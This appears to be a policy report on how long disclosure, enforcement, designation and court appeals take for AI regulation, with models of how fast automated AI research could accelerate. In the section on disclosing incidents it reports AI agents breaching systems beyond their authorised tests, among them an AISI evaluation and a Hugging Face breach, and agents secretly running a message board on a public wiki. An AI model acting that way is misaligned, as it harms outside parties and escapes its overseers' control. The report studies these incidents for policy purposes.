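| Later updates on a model | After material changes; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New report for a substantially modified version | New report for a substantially modified version |
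| Risk from internal use | No fixed interval | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Summary every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Safety framework | Review at least every 12 months | Review at least once a year; publication of material changes within 30 days | Review at least once a year; publication of material changes within 30 days |
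| Incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Official review | No fixed date for the compute threshold | Yearly recommendations on definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from 1 January 2028 |

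A large developer whose models exceed both compute thresholds already has the duties in the California column, and those in the EU column if it sells its models in the EU. It must publish and follow a safety framework in California, assess systemic risks in the EU, and report on new models and qualifying incidents in both. It must also give California a summary of any assessment it makes of the risks from internal use. New York's duties take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these duties depends on how much of the developer's research is done by AI.

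## How long disclosure, investigation and appeal have taken

Most deadlines in these laws apply to developers, with few for the officials who review their submissions or the courts that hear challenges. The best guide to how long review and court challenges will take is therefore how long similar cases have taken.

### Disclosing an incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at AISI flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the activity began on 25 July and that staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account a week after the discovery, on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. By then it had reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, warned the software platform GitHub and written a technical report,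 which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long.

The three-day delay before the alert was avoidable. AISI had relied on general security monitoring, which flagged the traffic only afterwards. It is now introducing monitoring of each evaluation as it runs.

Another incident took much longer to become public. In May and June 2026, AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a small German-language programming wiki as a message board. The edits went undetected until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four outside researchers announced the discovery on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki. They believed that OpenAI had found the message board earlier and said nothing.

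OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident, but accounts differ on how long it had known. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, writes that OpenAI stayed silent for weeks, while Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that it seems to have known "many months before". The edits began in May, so OpenAI can't have known for much more than four months. The agents were certainly active on 26 May, 101 days before the announcement.

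AISI had found a problem in its own evaluation and chose to publish it quickly. In the wiki case, the public learned of the activity because the agents had left thousands of messages on a website anyone could read. A company that crosses an automation threshold produces no such public evidence. Even for incidents that affect outsiders, the public record is incomplete. LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

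An independent account takes longer than a company's own statement, but not necessarily much longer. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which Moody summarizes, mostly covered events between 7 and 13 July. METR published it on 26 August, 44 days after that period ended.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission began asking about the Hugging Face breach, and about a similar incident at Anthropic, within weeks. It has moved more slowly since then:

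| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the breach of Hugging Face |
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 August | The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models begins |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 14 October | Press reports name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of such requests |
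| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, describes the July talks. At that point the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its dealings with developers before 2 August as informal. The Office gained the power to compel answers on 2 August and used it 22 days later, going by the date in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

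It is unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. However, the topics that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described in October (security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used) were much the same as those she had described in August to Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The October reports may therefore concern requests sent in August. Formal proceedings opened on 31 December would come 129 days after requests sent on 24 August, or less than three months after requests sent in October.

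Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents before the formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. An authority that starts with informal questions may get useful answers sooner, but it loses time if it has to ask again.

After opening proceedings, the Commission would still have most of the work to do. It can evaluate a company's models, ask the company to take specific measures and fine it up to 3% of annual turnover. No such case has yet finished under the AI Act, but cases under the EU's platform laws give some idea of how long one might take. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act on 18 December 2023 and fined it on 5 December 2025, 718 days later. Its cases against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act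 took 394 days, from 25 March 2024 to 23 April 2025. At those speeds, an AI Act case opened at the end of December would end in a fine in 2028.

That wait does not necessarily lengthen the recognition lag, because the rules already apply to the companies. But a company that disputes that the law covers it may not change its behaviour until the authority decides.

Such a dispute has already begun. Lawyers told Euronews that the AI Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, which added to the pressure. Three days later, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning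 how far the EU's powers extend. A duty based on research automation would face the same objection, since it would regulate internal research directly.

### Designating a company

The platform laws provide better evidence on designation than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", and the Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms that the Commission designates as "very large". Both laws use numerical thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU.

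ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to notify the Commission by 3 July 2023 that it met the gatekeeper thresholds. The Commission designated it on 5 September, 64 days later, and the law gave it about six months to comply. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023. The Commission designated the first group, including Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando, on 25 April, 67 days later. Their new duties applied four months after designation.

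The official review therefore took about two months in both cases, less than the 90 days in the imagined designation of an AI developer. The compliance periods were 184 days for ByteDance and 122 days for the other two, much longer than the imagined 60 days.

Designation takes longer when it requires more judgment. Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, did not meet all the numerical thresholds for a gatekeeper service. The Commission opened an investigation on the day it designated ByteDance and designated iPadOS 237 days later, on 29 April 2024. A trigger such as "AI has doubled the pace of research" would be closer to this case than to a count of users, because officials would have to weigh conflicting evidence.

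All three companies challenged their designations in the EU's General Court and lost:

| | ByteDance | Zalando | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | 5 September 2023 | 25 April 2023 | 25 April 2023 |
| Duties begin | 7 March 2024 | Late August 2023 | Late August 2023 |
| Suspension | Refused on 9 February 2024 | None | One duty only, for 182 days |
| Judgment | 17 July 2024 | 3 September 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
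| Designation to judgment | 316 days | 862 days | 939 days |

ByteDance got a judgment sooner because the court used an expedited procedure. Even so, the judgment came 132 days after the duties had begun.

Zalando's case was partly about how to count its users. The company had reported about 83 million monthly users but argued that only some had seen offers from outside sellers, the part of its shop that the law covered. The court held that the Commission could count all of them because Zalando could not tell which ones had seen those offers. An AI developer could similarly argue that only some of the work that people and agents do together should count as automated. If a court followed Zalando's case, it might count all of that work if the developer's records were too poor to separate it, which would give the developer a reason to keep better records.

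### When a lawsuit delays the duty

As in the imagined case, an appeal lengthens the recognition lag only if a court or agency suspends the duty while the appeal is pending. Zalando's lawsuit lasted more than two years but added nothing to the lag, because the company had to comply from August 2023. If a court had suspended the duties until judgment, they would have begun about 740 days later.

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company must keep complying with a decision while challenging it in court, unless a judge suspends the decision. To get a suspension, the company must show that its case has some merit and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Money that the company could later recover rarely counts as irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the company's interests against the public's.

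ByteDance failed this test. It argued that compliance would expose confidential information about how it profiles TikTok's users, but the court's president found that it had not shown a real risk of this. AI developers would probably make a similar argument against outside auditors, and theirs could be stronger, because an auditor who had seen an unreleased training method would still know it if the company later won.

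Amazon was more successful at first. On 27 September 2023, the court's president suspended its duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site, though Amazon still had to compile the archive. The Commission appealed, and on 27 March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, lifted the suspension. The vice-president accepted that publication might seriously harm Amazon, but gave more weight to the public interest because a suspension could delay achieving the law's aims by several years. A regulator could argue that such a delay would do even more harm in a case about automated research.

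Amazon's case also suggests a compromise for AI. A court could suspend auditors' access to a developer's systems but still require the developer to keep the records the auditors would need. If the developer lost, the auditors could start without further preparation.

In the United States, suing a federal agency does not automatically suspend its decision. The Administrative Procedure Act allows the agency or the court to postpone a rule while the case continues. Courts usually consider the Supreme Court's four factors from *Nken v. Holder* (2009): whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a suspension, whether a suspension would harm others, and where the public interest lies.

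The formal tests are similar, but American companies can show irreparable harm more easily. They generally cannot recover from the federal government the cost of complying with an unlawful rule, so some appeals courts treat that cost as irreparable. Challengers can also often choose among several courts.

Courts can suspend a new rule quickly. On 5 November 2021, the US workplace safety agency published an emergency rule that required large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. A federal appeals court suspended it the next day. Another court lifted the suspension on 17 December, but the Supreme Court suspended the rule again on 13 January 2022 because it thought the agency had probably exceeded its powers. The agency withdrew the rule that month. An agency that used an old statute to regulate automated AI research would run the same risk.

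Agencies sometimes suspend their own rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted a rule on climate-related disclosures on 6 March 2024. It suspended the rule 29 days later because of lawsuits, and in March 2025, after a change of government, it stopped defending the rule in court. A suspension may therefore still be in place after the officials who wanted the rule have left office.

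State laws such as SB 53 can also be challenged in court before they take effect. California enacted a law on children's online safety in September 2022, to take effect in July 2024, but a federal judge blocked it in September 2023. In August 2024, an appeals court upheld the block on one of the law's main requirements, that companies write reports on the risks their online services pose to children. The court thought this requirement probably violated the companies' freedom of speech, because it would make them give opinions about harmful content. A requirement to report the share of research done by AI should be easier to defend, because companies would be reporting a fact rather than an opinion.

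### Writing the rules

Like New York's late start, the time it takes to make a law or regulation adds to the recognition lag only for developers that meet the trigger condition before the duty exists. Changing an outdated trigger also takes time.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken an average of about four years to complete, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average. The SEC's climate rule took 716 days from proposal to adoption.

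The closest American precedent for an automation report is a regulation proposed under President Biden. On 30 October 2023, he ordered the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies training very large AI models. On 11 September 2024, the department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations that California later adopted. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, almost 15 months after Biden signed it.

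The EU took longer to enact a much broader law. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to LawAI. Those rules became enforceable in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, but developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

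The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, so the EU took less than nine months to delay duties that had taken more than three years to enact.

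The postponement happened partly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. A law on automated research could have the same problem, because no standard yet exists for deciding when AI has led a task. Authorities also miss their own deadlines. According to 高, EU governments had to set up contact points for enforcing the Act by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026.

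Legislatures can be quicker. SB 53 took effect less than a year after its introduction in January 2025. Much of the debate had already taken place over SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The process took almost 23 months if counted from the introduction of that earlier bill.

### When officials acted within days

Governments have sometimes imposed duties on AI companies within days. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The authority found the answer unsatisfactory, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. The Commission has already spent many times as long on its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

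The US government acted faster still in 2022. On 26 August, it told the chip designer Nvidia by letter that exports of its most powerful AI chips to China would need a licence from that day. There was no public consultation or period to prepare.

In both cases, the authority already had the legal power it needed and used it against a named company. Neither had to establish a disputed quantity first, because the US government could judge Nvidia's chips by their technical specifications and the Italian authority acted on DeepSeek's own reply. Both orders were prohibitions, which a company can obey more quickly than a duty to admit auditors or build a monitoring system.

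An authority could act as quickly on automated research if a statute gave it a similar power and it already had the figures. It would still have to persuade a court that it had interpreted the figures correctly. The American vaccine rule was published 57 days after the president's announcement, and the first court suspended it the next day.

### What carries over to AI research

The incident cases are the weakest guide because an agent's unauthorised action happens on a specific date, and a security alarm may detect it. The AI share of research rises gradually, however, and staff may disagree for weeks about whether it has passed 50%. AISI's seven days are therefore a reasonable estimate of how long an organisation takes to publish a finding it already accepts, but not of how long it takes to reach that finding.

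The platform cases are closer comparisons, because officials compared a company's own figures with a threshold and the company then went to court. But TikTok, Amazon and Zalando had large user bases before the platform laws applied. The 64 and 67 days cover only the time the Commission took after the figures were due, and leave out the earlier time each company spent above the threshold. Users are also easier to count than AI-led tasks, so a first designation based on research automation would probably take longer than two months. The 237 days for iPadOS may be a better guide if the trigger requires officials to judge the pace of progress.

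Where the lawsuit is filed may matter more than any of these differences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies that do much of their research in the United States, where a duty to admit auditors would most directly affect them. An EU court would probably leave such a duty in force during an appeal unless the company showed that its secrets were at serious risk. A US court could suspend the duty within days, and it might then stay suspended until a final judgment.

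## Models of how fast automated research could accelerate

The earlier overshoot calculation assumed that automation rises at a steady rate. The feedback loop could speed it up, while improvements becoming harder to find could slow it down. Most forecasts of automated research combine both effects in an equation that economists already used for technological progress in general.

### The feedback loop as an equation

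Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let R be the research effort. Economists call the standard model the Jones model, after Charles Jones:

dS/dt = c × S^(1−b) × R^a

Here dS/dt is the speed of improvement and c is a constant. If b is 0, a research team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If b is above 0, that percentage falls as the software gets better, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent a is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

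Dividing by S gives the growth rate, which is proportional to R^a ÷ S^b. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire researchers. Once AI does all the research, R is proportional to S, since software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to S^k, where k = a − b.

If k is above zero, progress keeps speeding up, which the literature calls a software intelligence explosion. If k is below zero, progress slows down. The time it takes to reach M times the starting level is

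t = (1 − M^(−k)) ÷ (g × k)

where g is the growth rate at the start. When k = 0, growth is steady and t = ln(M) ÷ g.

Suppose software is improving at a rate that would double it in 6 months, so g is about 0.116 per month. A 16-fold gain is four doublings:

| Months needed | k = 0.5 | k = 0 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 5.1 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Second doubling | 3.6 | 6 | 10.1 |
| Third doubling | 2.5 | 6 | 14.3 |
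| Fourth doubling | 1.8 | 6 | 20.3 |
| Total | 13 | 24 | 52 |

With k = 0.5, S becomes infinite after about 17 months, which is impossible. The equation contains no physical limits, so it can only describe the period before progress approaches them. It also assumes that AI does all the research, whereas Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026.

### Estimates of the returns to research

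*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a number closely related to k, the returns to research r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the Jones model r = a/b, so r above 1 is equivalent to k above zero. If parallel work causes no duplication (a = 1), then k = 1 − 1/r, so the column for k = 0.5 corresponds to r = 2 and the column for k = −0.5 to r = 2/3.

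Researchers can estimate r even before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

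Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures upwards. They thought r might double because better training methods combine with later improvements such as fine-tuning, and might double again because measures of efficiency mostly miss new capabilities. Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the number of chips stops growing. These adjustments are judgments, unlike the historical rates of improvement, which were measured.

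Later papers give their own estimates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relied on computer vision, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also covered language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 27 October 2026) gives the newest estimate and collects the others. The last two columns below apply the formula to each r, with a starting rate of one doubling in 6 months and a = 1.

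| Estimate | Central r | Range of r | Months to a 16-fold gain | Months across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, growing hardware | – | 1–4 | – | 10–24 |
| Eth and Davidson, fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 | – | 13–130 |
| Epoch AI, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 32 | 21–104 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 19 | 10–364 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 18 | 13–42 |
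| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 13 | 11–22 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of AI labour | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 22 | 12–203 |

Much of the debate is about whether r is above or below 1, which determines the long-run outcome but matters less over the first few doublings. An r of 0.9 gives a 16-fold gain in 28 months, and an r of 1.1 gives the same gain in 21 months. A legislator worried about the next two years would have reason to prepare in either case.

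The starting doubling time matters more, because every time in the table is proportional to it. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months in early 2025, and speculated that full automation would cut it to one or two months just by adding so many researchers. The 13 months in the first example would then shrink to between two and four. Progress could start fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In one of their illustrations, r is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in about ten months. Nobody has measured the starting doubling time under full automation, because no company has fully automated its research.

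Ho and Whitfill estimated r using counts of published papers as a measure of research effort, which they point out misses ideas borrowed from other fields. They also had only average rates of software progress, not a detailed history. The Jones model comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated research could multiply them many times over. The model puts no hard limit on parallel work, so with enough AI researchers it would predict almost instant progress, even though experiments would still take time to finish. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's post objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI company employees.

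### Whether computing power limits the loop

The calculations so far leave out the computing power that experiments need. Ho and Whitfill add it by multiplying labour and experiment compute together, as Cotra did for Anthropic, but with different weights. Compute gets an exponent of about two thirds, their estimate of its share of research spending, and labour gets the remaining third. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI labour then raises research effort by only 26%:

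2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

This cuts every estimate of r to a third. The central figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, so the loop slows down instead of speeding up. A 16-fold gain from the same starting rate takes 32 months instead of 13. The exponent of two thirds is an inference that holds only if markets for chips and researchers are competitive. Ho and Whitfill also had to guess the spending share, which they put between 59% and 75%.

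The product formula also fixes how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in that formula. Enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, scarce chips limit research however much labour is added. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, for instance, even unlimited labour could at most double the research effort.

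Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased computing power per employee when it became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

They got opposite answers depending on how they measured the input. When they used computing power, σ was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace it. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper over the decade but the largest models grew even faster,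 so an experiment at that scale became more expensive.

Both answers are uncertain. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version that counts experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. That version, which predicts a bottleneck, therefore depends most on the weakest data. The other version has better data, but its estimate changed a lot when they took model size into account, which should not happen if it is correctly specified.

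Eth and Davidson had already answered the general objection. They argued that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, or turn to methods that need little computing power, such as better prompting.

Efficiency gains let researchers test more ideas if experiments on small models are informative. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, researchers use the gains to make both larger, and the number of experiments stays the same. Eth and Davidson's best evidence that small experiments are informative is that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu allow for such extrapolation, but in their model it removes the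 computing bottleneck only if AI keeps getting better at it.

Others also expect compute to slow the loop, including Erdil and Barnett (2025) and Ho (2026), whom Chan and colleagues cite alongside Whitfill and Wu. Chan and colleagues summarize Erdil and Barnett as arguing that automating AI research alone probably will not accelerate AI progress, but consider at least some speed-up plausible themselves. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which fits Chan and colleagues' view better. But AI companies are still adding chips, so the finding does not show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

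Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test that would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Testing the largest experiments this way would take as much computing power as training a leading model, so few organisations could do it.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Work that still needs people could also limit how much research speeds up. Toner and colleagues call the simplest case of this the Amdahl's law model, after a rule from computer science. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, the limit would be a hundred times.

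This makes automation metrics hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues warn that research could be almost entirely automated yet accelerate little, because one remaining human task limits the pace. Automating that task could then greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics. A company could report 90% automation one quarter and 99% the next, and the nine-point increase would look less dramatic than the rise from 1% to 26% did.

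In a model by Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, an explosion in the pace of research requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can handle, and capability is the share of tasks it can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people end up holding back research. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

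Tadepalli's model sets a looser limit than Amdahl's law because more work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others. Once AI can do half the tasks, Amdahl's law allows research effort to double at most. Tadepalli's model allows up to a 5.9-fold increase, though only with unlimited AI labour.

The returns to efficiency are calculated in the same way as r, from annual growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

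0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

The top number is the growth of efficiency and the bottom one the growth of research staff. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share of research is shrinking:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

Both results have to exceed 1. The inputs vary a great deal in quality:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
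| Growth of research staff | 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year | Measured from headcounts, mainly since late 2022 |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93, a doubling every 131 days | Measured in METR's tests |
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year | Pooled from four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | Inferred by separating software from growth in computing power |
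| Spread of task lengths | 1.31 | Fitted to 96 METR tasks, which the model assumes are typical of research |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.61 | Borrowed from a model of AI and the economy |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The returns to efficiency fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of them, and the returns to capability between 0.60 and 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen.

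Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and its growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. The choice of source for the growth rate can by itself determine whether the model predicts an explosion. The price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test suggests growth of 1.17 a year, which gives returns of about 1.4. A study that retrained older model designs, and counted only gains that do not depend on scale, suggests growth of 0.09 a year, which gives returns of about 0.1.

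METR's newer tests suggest that time horizons are doubling faster, about every 3.6 months. Using that figure in the formula raises the returns to capability from 3.45 to about 4.1 but doesn't affect efficiency, so the overall result hardly changes. The formula also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, but its poor results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that it can't.

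The model omits experiment compute, the main subject of the previous debate, which makes an explosion look easier. But it also omits the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to research, which would make an explosion more likely. Chan, Winter and others, writing for GovAI a month earlier, were more confident and saw preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks.

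### The time that training takes

New software can take months to yield a better model if the company has to train that model from scratch. Davidson (2025), in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examines whether this delay would stop the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

Eth and Davidson's answer is that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain in efficiency, for example, a company could train its next model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it better. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together, however many there are, take

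2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 months.

If each takes 75% as long, they take 8 months. Retraining would make progress accelerate less quickly, because part of every gain would be used to save time. Davidson estimated from a simple simulation and related analysis that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. If the same factor applied to the 13-month example, the 16-fold gain would take 13 to 39 months.

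This estimate is tentative, as Davidson calls the note rough. It also assumes that shorter training runs remain possible. Eth and Davidson concede that a company might not be able to shorten each run while keeping r above 1. Companies can avoid some retraining by improving the tools around an existing model, but if those improvements run out, the length of a training run would again limit the pace.

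### Disagreements at the CSET workshop

Toner and colleagues attribute the disagreement at CSET's July 2025 workshop to different models of how automation would proceed, and describe four. In one, the "explosion" model, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the speed-up soon removes any remaining bottlenecks. In another, the "fizzle" model, automation also spreads, but the research no longer yields enough to keep progress accelerating. In a third, the Amdahl's law model, people permanently slow part of the process.

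The fourth model, the "expanding pie", is the only one in which the list of tasks keeps growing. Each time AI takes over some of the work, further progress requires something new that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it. An index based on a fixed list of tasks, like Anthropic's, could then approach 100% while people still did much of the important work.

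Each side could explain away the other's evidence. At the time, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that the models would soon catch up. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks might mean that the rest will follow quickly, or that AI has finished the tasks that are easy to describe and check and is about to reach the harder ones.

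Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Despite their differences, participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now. The models present the same difficulty, since returns of 0.9 and 1.1 look almost identical over the first doubling, when a regulator would have to decide.

They also disagreed about how soon automated research would affect the rest of the world. Some thought that an AI system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in laboratories and factories. If the second group is right, large effects outside the company would come some time after it automated its research, and Toner and colleagues note that governments could use that time to respond.

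## Comparing the legal delay with the speed of automation

Suppose a law imposes a duty on any developer whose AI systems lead half of its research. Judging by how long similar steps have taken, the duty could bind the developer anywhere from a few weeks to almost five years after it reaches that point. If automation continued at the pace of Anthropic's index between March and August 2026, the AI share would rise from 50% to 90% in about three months. A duty that applied automatically, based on monthly figures, would bind the developer shortly before the share reached 90%. A duty that required an outside assessment and an official review would bind it only afterward. If the law required a randomized study and a lawsuit, the duty would come too late even if automation moved at a quarter of that pace.

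### Three designs, timed from real cases

In the fastest design, the developer measures the AI share on the last day of each month, and the duty starts when the developer files a figure of half or more. Once the share reaches half, the next measurement is at most 31 days away. Anthropic published its August index 17 days after the month ended, and its July figures on computing power 59 days after the month ended, so measurement and filing take 17 to 59 days. No official has to decide anything, so the total delay is 17 to 90 days.

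The second design has quarterly reports, outside evaluators who check them and an agency that decides whether the duty applies. Outside checks can be fairly quick when the company has already written up its case. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its review 29 days later, on 12 March. Adding 17 days for the developer to produce its figures gives 46 days. METR's assessment of research acceleration took 85 days because METR had to gather its own evidence. The agency's decision could take another 64 days, as the European Commission's designation of ByteDance did, or 237, as its designation of iPadOS did. With a wait of up to 92 days, the total is between 110 and 414 days.

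In the slowest design, the authority relies on a randomized study that starts once a year. METR's first study took about 150 days, and the biology trial took 237 days from its first session to publication. The authority then designates the developer, which appeals and gets its duty suspended. Amazon's suspension lasted 182 days, but a suspension until judgment could have lasted as long as Amazon's case, which took 939 days. The whole process takes 396 to 1,778 days.

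| Stage (days) | Monthly metric, self-executing duty | Outside assessment, quarterly reports, agency review | Yearly randomized study, designation, suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next reading or study | 0–31 | 0–92 | 0–365 |
| Measurement and filing | 17–59 | 46–85 | 150–237 |
| Official review | None | 64–237 | 64–237 |
| Suspension | None | None | 182–939 |
| **Total** | **17–90** | **110–414** | **396–1,778** |
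| Total with 122–184 days to prepare | 139–274 | 232–598 | 518–1,962 |

The upper totals apply only if every stage is slow, which is unlikely. The lower totals apply only if the developer crosses the threshold just before a reading, which is about as unlikely unless readings are frequent. The court figures come from the EU, and a suspension in the United States could last longer.

The last row adds the four to six months that the EU's platform laws gave designated companies to comply. A ban doesn't need such a period, since a developer could, for instance, stop its agents from launching training runs without human approval on the day the ban took effect. Bringing in auditors takes longer because they need offices, accounts and security checks. In the monthly design, this preparation would take longer than all the other stages combined. In the slowest design, the developer could prepare during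 the suspension, so the last row may overstate that design's total.

The only comparable real case is METR's review of the models Anthropic had in July, which fits the second column. The result came after 113 days, already slightly longer than the column's shortest total.

### What Anthropic's index would imply

The earlier overshoot calculation used a steady rise of five percentage points a month, which would eventually take the share past 100%. A common way to avoid this is to work with the log-odds of the share p:

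log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

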